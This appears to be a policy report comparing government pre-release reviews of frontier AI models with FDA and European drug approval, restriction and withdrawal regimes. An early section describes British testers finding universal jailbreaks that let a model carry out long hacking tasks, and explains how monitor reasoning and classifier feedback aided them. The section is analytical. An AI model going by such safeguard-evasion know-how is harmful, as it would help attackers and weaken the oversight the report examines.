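Four private firms had been attacking the models' safeguards since 3 June, and OpenAI said it had dealt with everything they found before launch. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran the US government's tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer its questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI's July card describes the work of the private firms, Irregular and the British government's institute, including a summary of the institute's findings. Its chapters on hacking ability and safeguards contain no findings from CAISI, and no summary of CAISI's findings is public.

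### The British jailbreaks

The British results are directly relevant to OpenAI's case for release. OpenAI worries less about a jailbreak that works for only one request, because serious hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of getting each request past the safeguards and needs 100 to succeed. The chance that all 100 get through is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Real attackers can retry, so their true odds would be better, but repeated obstacles and the risk of losing the account would still slow them.

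This argument fails for universal jailbreaks, because the same trick keeps working. The institute found them in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

The testers had advantages an ordinary attacker would lack. They knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, could read the monitoring system's reasoning and got immediate feedback on what the classifiers flagged. An outsider would probably need much longer. OpenAI also deserves credit for publishing a result that weakens its case.

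Still, the contrast with Fable 5 is hard to explain from the public record. Officials forced Fable 5 offline after a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow. Less than a month later, they raised no public objection to GPT-5.6, even though Britain's testers expected more universal jailbreaks for it. The two models went through different tests, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 was less safe. CAISI may have had evidence that justified the difference, or officials may have concluded that they had overreacted in June.

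### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had signed an order on such testing before any of this happened, but officials had until 1 August to work out the details. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for two things:

- a classified set of tests to determine which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models";
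- a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, consults other officials and then decides which models are covered. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review.

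Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before general release, but the order sets no timetable for moving from those partners to the public.

The order also does not define what counts as passing. The classified threshold determines whether a model is powerful enough to examine, not whether its safeguards are good enough for release. The order contains no standard for safeguards, no duty to publish findings and no appeal, partly because it rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance, so developers have no legal test to pass.

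That led to a dispute in July. OpenAI said the government's leadership had given it a green light, but a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. Both accounts may be accurate, since OpenAI had no legal duty to wait but had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the action against Anthropic, the programme was voluntary in name only.

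### The framework since August

Officials finished the framework by the deadline, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The leading companies agreed to it at a White House meeting on 4 August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The White House had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor expected it to resemble the reviews already under way and pointed out that companies left out of the briefing would struggle to decide whether to join.

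Because the framework is secret, it is hard to tell how officials have applied it. OpenAI's next generation, GPT-6, had appeared in independent rankings by October, but there seems to be no public account of whether the NSA's director classed it as covered or what any review found.

Slightly more is known about Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model on 28 October in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, describing it as Google's strongest, with leading cybersecurity skills. Google first gave it only to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. According to TrustList, a software directory that summarized the announcement in its own *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Google was also taking part in the government's voluntary testing.

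Safety was at least part of the reason for the limited opening, by Google's account. The company said it would open the model more widely after gathering feedback and improving its guardrails, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*. Starting with defenders also fits a concern about hacking. But the early announcement had commercial value too, because it put Google at the top of a prominent ranking before most customers could use the model. Saying that safeguards need a little more time is also a weaker claim than saying a model is too dangerous for the public, as Anthropic did in April.

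Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, thirteen days after the announcement (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). GPT-5.6's preview also lasted thirteen days. The scores that TrustList copied from Google's October post, including 54.8% on a test of writing exploits, came from the model without its guardrails. They help show why Google might have been cautious, but they can't show whether the guardrails were ready in November.

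### What a government clearance is worth

A government review has some advantages over a developer's own tests. Officials may know from intelligence which attacks hostile states are preparing and which systems are vulnerable. A company can show them details of its safeguards that would help attackers if published. The reviewers also don't profit from new customers. Altman, who had just got the release he wanted, called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

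Some secrecy is therefore reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell why a review ended. CAISI may have been satisfied with GPT-5.6's safeguards or run out of time, or senior officials may have decided that the delay was hurting American companies too much. The White House's denial further weakens the clearance as evidence, because a government that says it granted no permission has not vouched for the model.

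Critics also worry that officials could use the process for other purposes. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that often opposes the administration, imagines a president giving one political party early access to a model, or holding back a company whose competitor he has invested in. It offers no evidence that anything like this happened with GPT-5.6. The concern extends beyond Trump's opponents. Dean Ball, who used to advise his administration on AI, argued that the country had an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules", as Roytburg and Nolan reported. In July, Altman responded to reports that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5% stake in the company, saying they contained many inaccuracies. Such a stake would give the government a financial interest in OpenAI's releases.

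A clearance is evidence that a model is safe only to the extent that the government would have objected to an unsafe one. The Fable 5 order shows that officials are willing to act. But the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both ended within three weeks, without the government publishing any test results. One would expect this whether the companies had quickly fixed real problems or the reviews were always going to end in release.

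## Drugs approved on condition of later proof

A drug company normally has to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug helps patients before selling it. Since 1992, an exception called accelerated approval has let companies sell drugs for serious diseases before the proof is complete. AI developers also release models before the evidence is complete. Anthropic launched Fable 5 while the British institute was still trying to break its safeguards, but no published rule required the company to act on the result.

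### How accelerated approval works

The process has five steps:

1. The company has a drug for a serious or life-threatening disease that existing treatments do not handle well.
2. It shows that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that stands in for the benefit patients care about. The FDA must find the effect "reasonably likely" to predict that benefit. It can also accept an intermediate endpoint, an early result in the patients themselves.
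3. The FDA approves the drug, and doctors prescribe it.
4. The company runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit is real.
5. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, or the company does not run it properly, the FDA may withdraw the approval.

The evidence at the second step is usually thin. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues, 2025) examined 133 cancer approvals that had since been converted to regular approval or withdrawn. The main trials had a median of 130 patients, and 68% had no comparison group. Most trials measured the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Tumours can shrink without the patient living any longer, for example because they soon grow back.

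The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, and it can withdraw approval for one use and leave the others. In June 2020 it gave accelerated approval to Zepzelca for people whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after platinum-based chemotherapy. The maker, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, then ran a confirmatory trial with 724 people. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on older chemotherapy. Jazz announced this result in June 2026 and agreed to give up the approval, which the FDA withdrew on 30 September (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Zepzelca caused fewer serious side effects than the older drugs, but patients had taken it for six years before anyone knew that it would not lengthen their lives. It remains approved for another use, based on a separate trial.

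### The European version

The European Union has granted conditional marketing authorisations since 2006. According to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*, the benefits must appear to outweigh the risks on the evidence available, and the company must be likely to supply fuller data in good time. The company must renew the authorisation every year until the data are complete. The European Medicines Agency publishes each company's "specific obligations", the studies it must complete (*Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*).

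An American accelerated approval lasts until someone ends it. A European conditional approval must be renewed every year, which ought to make it easier to end, but the authorities have seldom refused a renewal. *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* gives the example of ataluren, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, which stayed on sale at over €200,000 per patient per year after further trials failed to establish that it worked. The European Commission declined to renew its approval in 2025, more than ten years after first authorising it.

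European conditional approvals stay open partly because the regulator sets long deadlines. Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, followed 26 cancer medicines and found that the median time from authorisation to the last due date was almost four years. Fourteen of the medicines were still conditional in March 2025, but only four of those had passed their last deadline, according to the dates in the study.

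### Makena

Makena is a hormone injection that doctors gave to pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in February 2011 on the strength of one trial, and required another. Stein, in *Final Closing Summary*, set out the results of both for the FDA's drug centre, the division that reviews medicines:

| Outcome | First trial, 463 women: Makena | First trial: placebo | Second trial, 1,708 women: Makena | Second trial: placebo |
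|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Death or serious illness in newborns | Not a planned measure of benefit | Not a planned measure of benefit | 5.4% | 5.2% |

The first trial of Makena looked convincing, but its placebo group did unexpectedly badly. The researchers had expected 37% of women on placebo to give birth before 37 weeks, and hoped Makena would cut this to 25%. Instead, the rates were 55% on placebo and 37% on Makena. The apparent benefit came from the high placebo rate, which may have reflected chance or an unusually high-risk group of women.

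The FDA had also treated the timing of birth as an intermediate endpoint, assuming that a later birth would probably predict a healthier baby. But Stein noted that labour may start early because conditions in the womb have become harmful, in which case delaying it might not help the baby.

The second trial found no benefit on either measure. It was large enough to rule out a reduction of more than 12% in births before 37 weeks, so chance is a poor explanation for the result.

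That trial took nearly a decade, partly because the drug was already on sale. Few American women wanted to risk getting a placebo when a doctor could prescribe Makena. Only 22% of participants came from the United States, and 61% came from Russia and Ukraine, according to *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone*. The drug's owner later argued that these women had been at lower risk than those in the first trial, and that the result therefore did not count against the drug in America. Early approval had slowed the trial and, by pushing recruitment abroad, given the company grounds to dispute the result.

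### Why removal took four years

The company announced the failed trial in March 2019, but the FDA did not remove Makena until April 2023.

| Stage | Dates | Months, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| From the trial result to the drug centre's proposal to withdraw approval | March 2019 to October 2020 | 19 |
| Until the FDA granted the company a hearing | October 2020 to August 2021 | 10 |
| Preparing for the hearing | August 2021 to October 2022 | 14 |
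| From the hearing to the final decision | October 2022 to April 2023 | 6 |

The longest delay came before the company could appeal. In October 2019 outside advisers voted 16 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit to babies, and 13 of the 16 saw no substantial evidence that Makena worked at all. The drug centre then took almost a year to propose withdrawal.

The company then used its right to a hearing. This was only the second hearing of its kind, as Citeline's *Makena Follows Avastin's Path With US FDA Hearing On Accelerated Approval Withdrawal* pointed out, so officials had little practice. The acting head of the FDA stepped aside because she had worked on the case before. In *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, Witten (2023) describes a year of preparation in which she settled disputes over documents and asked both sides what kinds of experts should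 sit on the panel.

By the time of the hearing, Makena belonged to Covis, which conceded that the second trial had not confirmed the drug's benefit. Covis proposed keeping it on sale for women at higher risk while running another study. It also argued that withdrawal would leave minority women, who suffer most from premature birth, without an option, and that some patients would turn to less regulated versions from compounding pharmacies. The FDA's drug centre replied that no group of women had responded better than the rest. Covis had selected its higher-risk group partly by how often women on placebo gave birth early at each trial site, which a doctor cannot use to choose patients.

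The advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during a new study, although several thought it could still work for somebody. One of these, Dr Ellenberg, said the evidence was "back to square zero" but added that "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work". The uncertain result counted against the company because it had promised proof. The patient representative said that if she might be assigned to a placebo, "I would find a way to get it", which is why a new trial would struggle if Makena stayed on sale.

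The final decision took effect the same day and also covered generic copies. According to Fortune (2023), it was the first time the FDA had forced a drug off the market after approving it on early data. The earlier hearing had ended one use of the cancer drug Avastin, which stayed on sale for other uses. In other cases, companies had given up once the FDA made its intentions clear.

### Aduhelm

The dispute over Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, was about the surrogate endpoint. In 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two matching trials early because they seemed unlikely to succeed. A later analysis found that patients on the high dose declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

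The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021 by switching to accelerated approval, on the basis that the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. It had not asked the advisers to vote on whether clearing amyloid was likely to help patients, and three of them resigned. Biogen had until 2030 to complete the confirmatory trial. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for Aduhelm outside clinical trials, so few patients received it. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether patients benefited.

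### How often the proof arrives

Three studies of cancer drugs give an idea of how these approvals usually end.

| Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 US uses approved 1992–2022, as of August 2024 | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| 46 US uses approved 2013–2017, after more than five years | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| 26 EU medicines authorised 2017–2022, as of March 2025 | 38% | 8% | 54% |

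The first row comes from Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues, the second from a study described in the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), and the third from Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues. Some of the unresolved cases are recent, but the trials still running in the second row had continued for a median of 6.3 years after approval.

Conversion does not always mean that patients live longer. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 converted approvals and found that the confirmatory trial had shown a survival benefit in 34. Only 35 of the trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. (Aaron Kesselheim, the senior author of both Tibau studies, was one of the advisers who resigned over Aduhelm.) *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes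 of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, the source for the second row, found that 29 of 48 conversions again relied on surrogate measures. A surrogate can be reasonable for a slow disease, because survival data may take many years. But a company that supports one surrogate with another still hasn't shown the clinical benefit that the confirmatory trial was meant to test.

The European figures on benefit are even lower, though they measure something different. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues scored 18 medicines on a standard scale and found that 3 offered substantial benefit. They scored the trials behind the original authorisation, nearly all of which had no comparison group, so a low score may reflect either weak evidence or a weak drug.

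### The 2022 reform

In the United States, some companies had not enrolled any patients in the confirmatory trial, or even settled its design, more than a year after approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is*. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that the trial be under way before it approves the drug, or start within a set time afterwards, and to set enrolment targets, milestones and a completion date. The FDA explained how it would use these powers in two draft guidance documents, from December 2024 and January 2025, described in FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025).

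Some evidence indicates that starting early helps. In the study by Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, conversion took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at approval and 5.6 years if it wasn't. But companies may start sooner when they have more faith in a drug, so the rule will probably save less time than that comparison suggests.

The reform also shortened the withdrawal procedure, but the change did not apply to Makena because Congress exempted cases already in progress. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA One Step Closer To Makena Withdrawal*, the FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug whose maker appealed to a senior official from another part of the agency. The FDA proposed withdrawing Pepaxto in July 2023 and completed the withdrawal in February 2024. The process took about seven months, compared with thirty for Makena.

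In recent cases the system has worked faster, but mostly by agreement with companies. Zepzelca lost its approved use less than four months after the trial result, without a contested hearing. The FDA has also turned companies away before approval. In September 2026 Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew an application for a lung cancer drug after the agency told them that their data did not support accelerated approval (Taylor, 2026, *Merck, Daiichi pull lung cancer filing after FDA pushback deals another blow*). It is hard to know how much of this is due to the reform. AACR reported that the time to withdrawal had already fallen from 9.9 to 3.6 years among drugs approved between 2013 and 2017. That figure may overstate the fall, because the slowest withdrawals of recent drugs have not happened yet.

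A written obligation achieves little when nobody enforces it, as the FDA's other orders for studies after approval show. The agency approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 and required a further safety study of 300 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that the company had enrolled 21 by autumn 2025. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug, and in April 2026 it proposed to withdraw the approval.

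### Is early access worth it?

Supporters of accelerated approval argue that some patients will die before a full trial is finished and may reasonably choose a drug that might not work. The system has given patients some very good drugs, including imatinib, which greatly improved the outlook for people with one form of leukaemia.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examines what Medicare patients gained from 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. About 179,000 patients received these drugs early and together gained an estimated 76,000 years of life. Three of the 90 uses accounted for 68% of that gain.

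The same study also supports the critics. More than half of the patients took drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% took them for uses that the FDA or the company later withdrew. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. These estimates come from a model that extended the trial results over time, and they count only length of life, not relief of symptoms.

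Industry researchers are more optimistic. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found better outcomes in ordinary practice for most of the drugs it covered. Three of its four authors worked for Genentech, which makes cancer drugs. Comparisons outside randomised trials can also mislead if doctors give new drugs to healthier patients.

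Regulators can partly identify the strongest drugs in advance, which weakens the argument that those drugs justify the whole system. Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues found that the odds of later withdrawal were between four and five times as high for drugs whose first trial suggested only a small benefit. The FDA could therefore refuse more of the weak candidates and probably still keep most of the gain. Critics also worry about future patients. A speaker at a National Academies workshop described the argument that if people can buy a drug too early, they won't join trials, and nobody will learn whether it works. Makena is good evidence for that concern.

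### What an AI release could copy

A developer that releases a model on incomplete evidence could accept a similar obligation in writing. It would state what it does not yet know, which test will settle the question and what result would count as failure. Much of the evidence for recent releases resembles a surrogate endpoint. For example, the share of test attacks that a classifier blocks is used as a substitute for measuring whether criminals will do more damage. For Fable 5, Anthropic could have promised that the British institute would finish its attack on the safeguards and publish the result, and that access would again be limited to vetted users if the institute could reliably carry out a complete attack.

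The deadline would have to be much shorter than for drugs. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about five months, so a study due in four years would concern a model few people still used. The European rule that permission lapses without renewal would suit AI better than the American one, if renewal depended on the test. Every month of delay kept Makena on sale. If access ended automatically when the evidence was late, the developer would have a reason to hurry.

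Someone other than the developer would also have to judge the result, and the public should know in advance who. At the Makena hearing, the drug centre and the company argued in public before outside advisers, who explained their votes, and separate officials made the decision. That process was fair but extremely slow, while the Commerce Department acted quickly against Fable 5 but explained its action poorly. An AI scheme could combine speed with fairness by letting the judge suspend access at once and requiring a public hearing within a few weeks.

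A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but it can't withdraw open weights once they are published, so it would need to supply the proof first. Some evidence is also easier to collect before general release. Mosk could estimate how Mythos Preview affected defenders only because other firms did not have it. Similarly, the Makena researchers needed women who were willing to go without the drug.

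## Drugs restricted or withdrawn, then made available again

Drug regulators also have to decide when to lift restrictions they imposed for safety, which is closer to what an AI developer does when it releases a model it had withheld. The FDA let natalizumab back on the market after researchers estimated how often it caused a deadly infection. It lifted restrictions on rosiglitazone after deciding the evidence of danger was weaker than it had looked. It ended special controls on clozapine, whose danger nobody disputed, because it thought doctors could manage the danger without the controls, which kept some patients from treatment.

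### How the FDA restricts a drug

The FDA can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) when a warning on the label is not enough to keep a drug's benefits above its risks. The system took effect in March 2008, according to RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development, Second Edition*. Many of these programmes only supply information. AAFP's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* counted about 75 in late 2014, of which 36 consisted of letters, websites and fact sheets. The other 39 included stricter conditions, which the FDA calls "elements to assure safe use". The main ones are:

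- certification, which means that doctors and pharmacies must enrol, and often train, before they may prescribe or supply the drug;
- a registry, which records every patient who takes the drug and what happens to them;
- a required test, whose result must be on file before the pharmacy hands over the next supply.

These conditions work best together. A monthly blood test is only a recommendation if any pharmacy can supply the drug without seeing the result.

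The manufacturer has to provide all this. American Nurse, a nursing journal, points out that without such conditions the FDA might refuse to approve the drug or have it withdrawn. The only element every REMS must contain is a timetable for assessing whether the programme is meeting its goals. Apart from one promised report, Anthropic set no comparable schedule for reviewing its restriction of Claude Mythos Preview.

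### Natalizumab and a rare brain infection

Natalizumab (Tysabri) is an infusion for multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. It keeps immune cells from entering the brain, and in trials it reduced relapses by 67%, according to *Updates and advances in multiple sclerosis neurotherapeutics*. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in November 2004, when about 1,100 patients with multiple sclerosis had taken it for a year or more.

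Within weeks the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, reported cases of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. The JC virus, which causes it, is common and harmless to most people. Jones and Katz describe the first patients in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, an account from the FDA's neurology division. Two had multiple sclerosis, had taken natalizumab for more than two years in a trial and were also taking another drug that acts on the immune system; one of them died. A third patient, who had Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, died after eight doses. In February 2005 Biogen Idec withdrew the drug and the FDA halted all trials of it. About 7,000 people had started treatment between its approval and withdrawal, according to *Multiple sclerosis, natalizumab, and PML*.

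Nobody knew whether other patients had the infection without a diagnosis. Researchers re-examined 3,116 people who had received an average of about 18 monthly doses of the drug, and found no cases beyond the original three. Three cases in about 3,100 patients is a risk of roughly 1 in 1,000, although with so few cases the true figure could plausibly have been from 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000. Washington University's *Anti-inflammatory drug’s potentially deadly side effect found to be rare* (2006) disclosed that Biogen and its partner Elan funded the study.

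In March 2006 the FDA's outside advisers voted unanimously to bring back natalizumab (Tysabri), and the agency did so on 5 June. California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri* reported that studies had found the drug about twice as effective as existing drugs at preventing relapses. The agency acknowledged that more patients would die because of it, according to FDAnews (2006), and did not argue that anyone had made it safer. FDAnews also reported that an official called the decision to let the drug return "rare".

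The FDA acknowledged gaps in the evidence in its *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, published the same day. Nobody could predict who would get PML, and there was no treatment for it. The agency did not know whether the risk would be lower in patients who took natalizumab alone, or higher in those who took it for a long time. It therefore limited the drug to patients who took no other treatment for multiple sclerosis and for whom other drugs had failed or caused intolerable side effects.

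### What the natalizumab registry added

American patients could get the drug only through a programme called TOUCH, which Biogen Idec and Elan ran and reported on to the FDA. It worked as follows:

1. The doctor, the patient and the infusion centre enrol, and the patient has a brain scan, which makes a later infection easier to recognise.
2. Before every infusion, staff go through a checklist with the patient. If any answer suggests a problem, they may not give the drug until the prescribing doctor specifically permits it.
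3. The centre returns the checklist to the company. If it doesn't, the company, with some allowances, sends no more of the drug for that patient.
4. The doctor examines the patient after three and six months and every six months from then on, and must renew the authorisation every six months.

The third step is the best designed, because an infusion centre must report on its last supply of natalizumab to get the next one, and would soon run out if it stopped reporting.

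Enrolling every patient also lets the FDA calculate the infection rate, which is the number of infections divided by the number of patients treated. For an ordinary drug, both numbers are uncertain because doctors report side effects voluntarily and nobody has an exact list of users.

Jones and Katz credit this follow-up with identifying two groups at higher risk: patients who had taken natalizumab for more than two years, and those who had earlier taken drugs that suppress the immune system. In January 2012 the agency cleared a blood test for a third risk factor, antibodies to the JC virus, which reveal past exposure to it. The FDA's *New risk factor for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) associated with Tysabri (natalizumab)* (2012) gave these estimates for patients who test positive:

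| Time on natalizumab | PML risk without earlier immunosuppressants | PML risk with earlier immunosuppressants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 24 months | Under 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 25 to 48 months | 4 in 1,000 | 11 in 1,000 |

Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues (2012) estimated in *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy* that patients who test negative have a risk of 0.09 in 1,000 or less, about 120 times lower than the highest-risk group. Practical Neurology (2012) reported that all 54 infected patients whose earlier blood samples researchers could test had been positive. To avoid an estimate of zero, the researchers calculated the risk as if there had been one negative case.

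Doctors could now tell many patients that their own risk was tiny and warn others that it was above 1%, rather than giving everyone the same average. A patient who tests negative may still be at risk, because the test misses about 3% of people with the antibodies and a patient can catch the virus later.

The early estimate was too low for long-term users. By January 2012 doctors had reported 201 cases among about 96,600 patients worldwide, or 2.1 in 1,000, twice the 2006 estimate. Patients in the original re-examination had taken the drug for an average of about a year and a half, and the risk rises after two years. A safety study that covers the first months of use can be accurate about those months and still miss most of the danger. In 2006 the FDA had at least acknowledged that it did not understand the risk of long treatment, and follow-up was in place to measure it.

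Researchers have since used the TOUCH data to study whether patients can safely wait longer between infusions. *Controversies in neuroimmunology* describes a 2018 analysis in which longer intervals, defined in two ways, were associated with 94% and 88% lower risk of PML. However, patients were not randomly assigned to the intervals, and the review cautions that a longer gap might delay the infection rather than prevent it.

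It is much harder to say how many infections TOUCH itself prevented, because all American patients were in the programme and there was no similar group outside it for comparison. Jones and Katz, who helped to oversee the drug, ended their own account by asking "Does it really help?" *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticises the programme for not requiring doctors to do the antibody test or send the company the result. The programme had helped to establish which patients were at risk, and this test was the best way to identify them.

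### Rosiglitazone and the 2007 alarm

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. It had been on sale in the United States for eight years when the cardiologist Steve Nissen and a colleague published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier trials. Across 42 trials, they found 86 heart attacks among patients taking rosiglitazone and 72 among the others. When they compared patients within each trial and then combined the results, the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with rosiglitazone. *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs, gives the 95% confidence interval as 3% to 98%.

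PML is so rare that a handful of cases among natalizumab patients was alarming in itself. Heart attacks are common in people with diabetes, so one patient's heart attack could not show whether rosiglitazone was to blame. The case against the drug rested on a small difference between groups. According to *The Landscape of Glucose-Lowering Therapy and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, critics objected that Nissen had left out trials in which no patient had a heart attack. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) warned in *Rosiglitazone* that when trials record so few events, the result of a meta-analysis can change substantially with the method. Even so, the FDA's advisers had voted 20 to 3 in July 2007 that the evidence pointed to an increased risk.

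A large trial called RECORD, which European regulators had asked for in 2000, compared 2,220 patients on rosiglitazone with 2,227 on two standard diabetes drugs. It found no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital stays, but it could not rule out an increase in heart attacks. Patients and doctors also knew who was taking which drug, so their expectations could have influenced which events they reported. In 2010 the FDA's advisers worried that the trial had recorded suspiciously few events and might have missed some.

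In 2010, two FDA offices gave opposing recommendations on rosiglitazone (Avandia). Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, chose a compromise, according to Pink Sheet's *Anatomy Of The Avandia Decision*. That September, the European regulator suspended the drug, while the FDA restricted it to patients already doing well on it and those whom other drugs had failed to help and who did not want its closest competitor, pioglitazone. Doctors and patients had to enrol, and from November 2011 patients could get the drug only by post from certified pharmacies, as the FDA's *Updated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) to Restrict Access* (2011) set out. The number of patients taking it had already halved during 2010, to about 119,000. Under the restrictions, American use fell by more than 99%.

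At the same time, the FDA ended TIDE, a GSK trial designed to compare the heart safety of rosiglitazone and pioglitazone. MDedge reported that Woodcock expected to get the answers from an independent review of RECORD instead. Stopping TIDE protected its participants from a possible danger, but it also ended the kind of trial that could have established whether the danger was real.

### Re-examining RECORD

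The FDA required GSK to commission and pay for the review, and the Duke Clinical Research Institute carried it out. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes the process. A computer program and then staff searched GSK's records for any sign of a death, heart attack or stroke, and found 2,911 possible events. After the team removed duplicates and false leads, two doctors independently judged each remaining event without knowing which drug the patient had taken. A larger committee settled their disagreements. The team also contacted the trial's clinics for missing information.

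In the results below, a hazard ratio above 1 means an event happened at a higher rate with rosiglitazone. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Patients on rosiglitazone | Patients on standard drugs | Duke's hazard ratio | Original hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular or unexplained death, heart attack or stroke | 181 | 188 | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) |
| Heart attack | 68 | 60 | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) |
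| Stroke | 50 | 63 | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) |
| Death from any cause | 139 | 160 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

The two sets of results are nearly identical, even though Duke's doctors and the original doctors disagreed about the cause of about a fifth of the deaths both reviewed. This is good evidence that the original team did not distort the results by mishandling reports.

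Duke's review is much weaker evidence that rosiglitazone was safe for the heart. Its interval for heart attacks runs from a 20% reduction to a 59% increase, which includes both no effect and the 43% increase Nissen had reported. The review could not remove the bias of an open-label trial or recover heart attacks that clinics had never recorded. Duke's doctors thought 35% of the events lacked enough information for a confident judgment, though excluding those events did not change the conclusion. Mahaffey and colleagues wrote that settling the question definitively would require a large trial in which neither patients nor doctors know who gets the drug, such as TIDE, which the FDA had stopped.

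### The decision on rosiglitazone, and those who disagreed

In June 2013, 26 advisers considered the review. Thirteen voted to modify the restrictions, seven to remove them, five to keep them and one to withdraw the drug, according to BioCentury's *FDA panel backs looser Avandia REMS* (2013). All said they could not completely rule out a risk. CardioExchange's *FDA Advisory Panel Backs Looser Restrictions on Avandia* (2013) reported that Kenneth Mahaffey, who had led the Duke review, conceded under questioning that RECORD was not strong evidence of safety.

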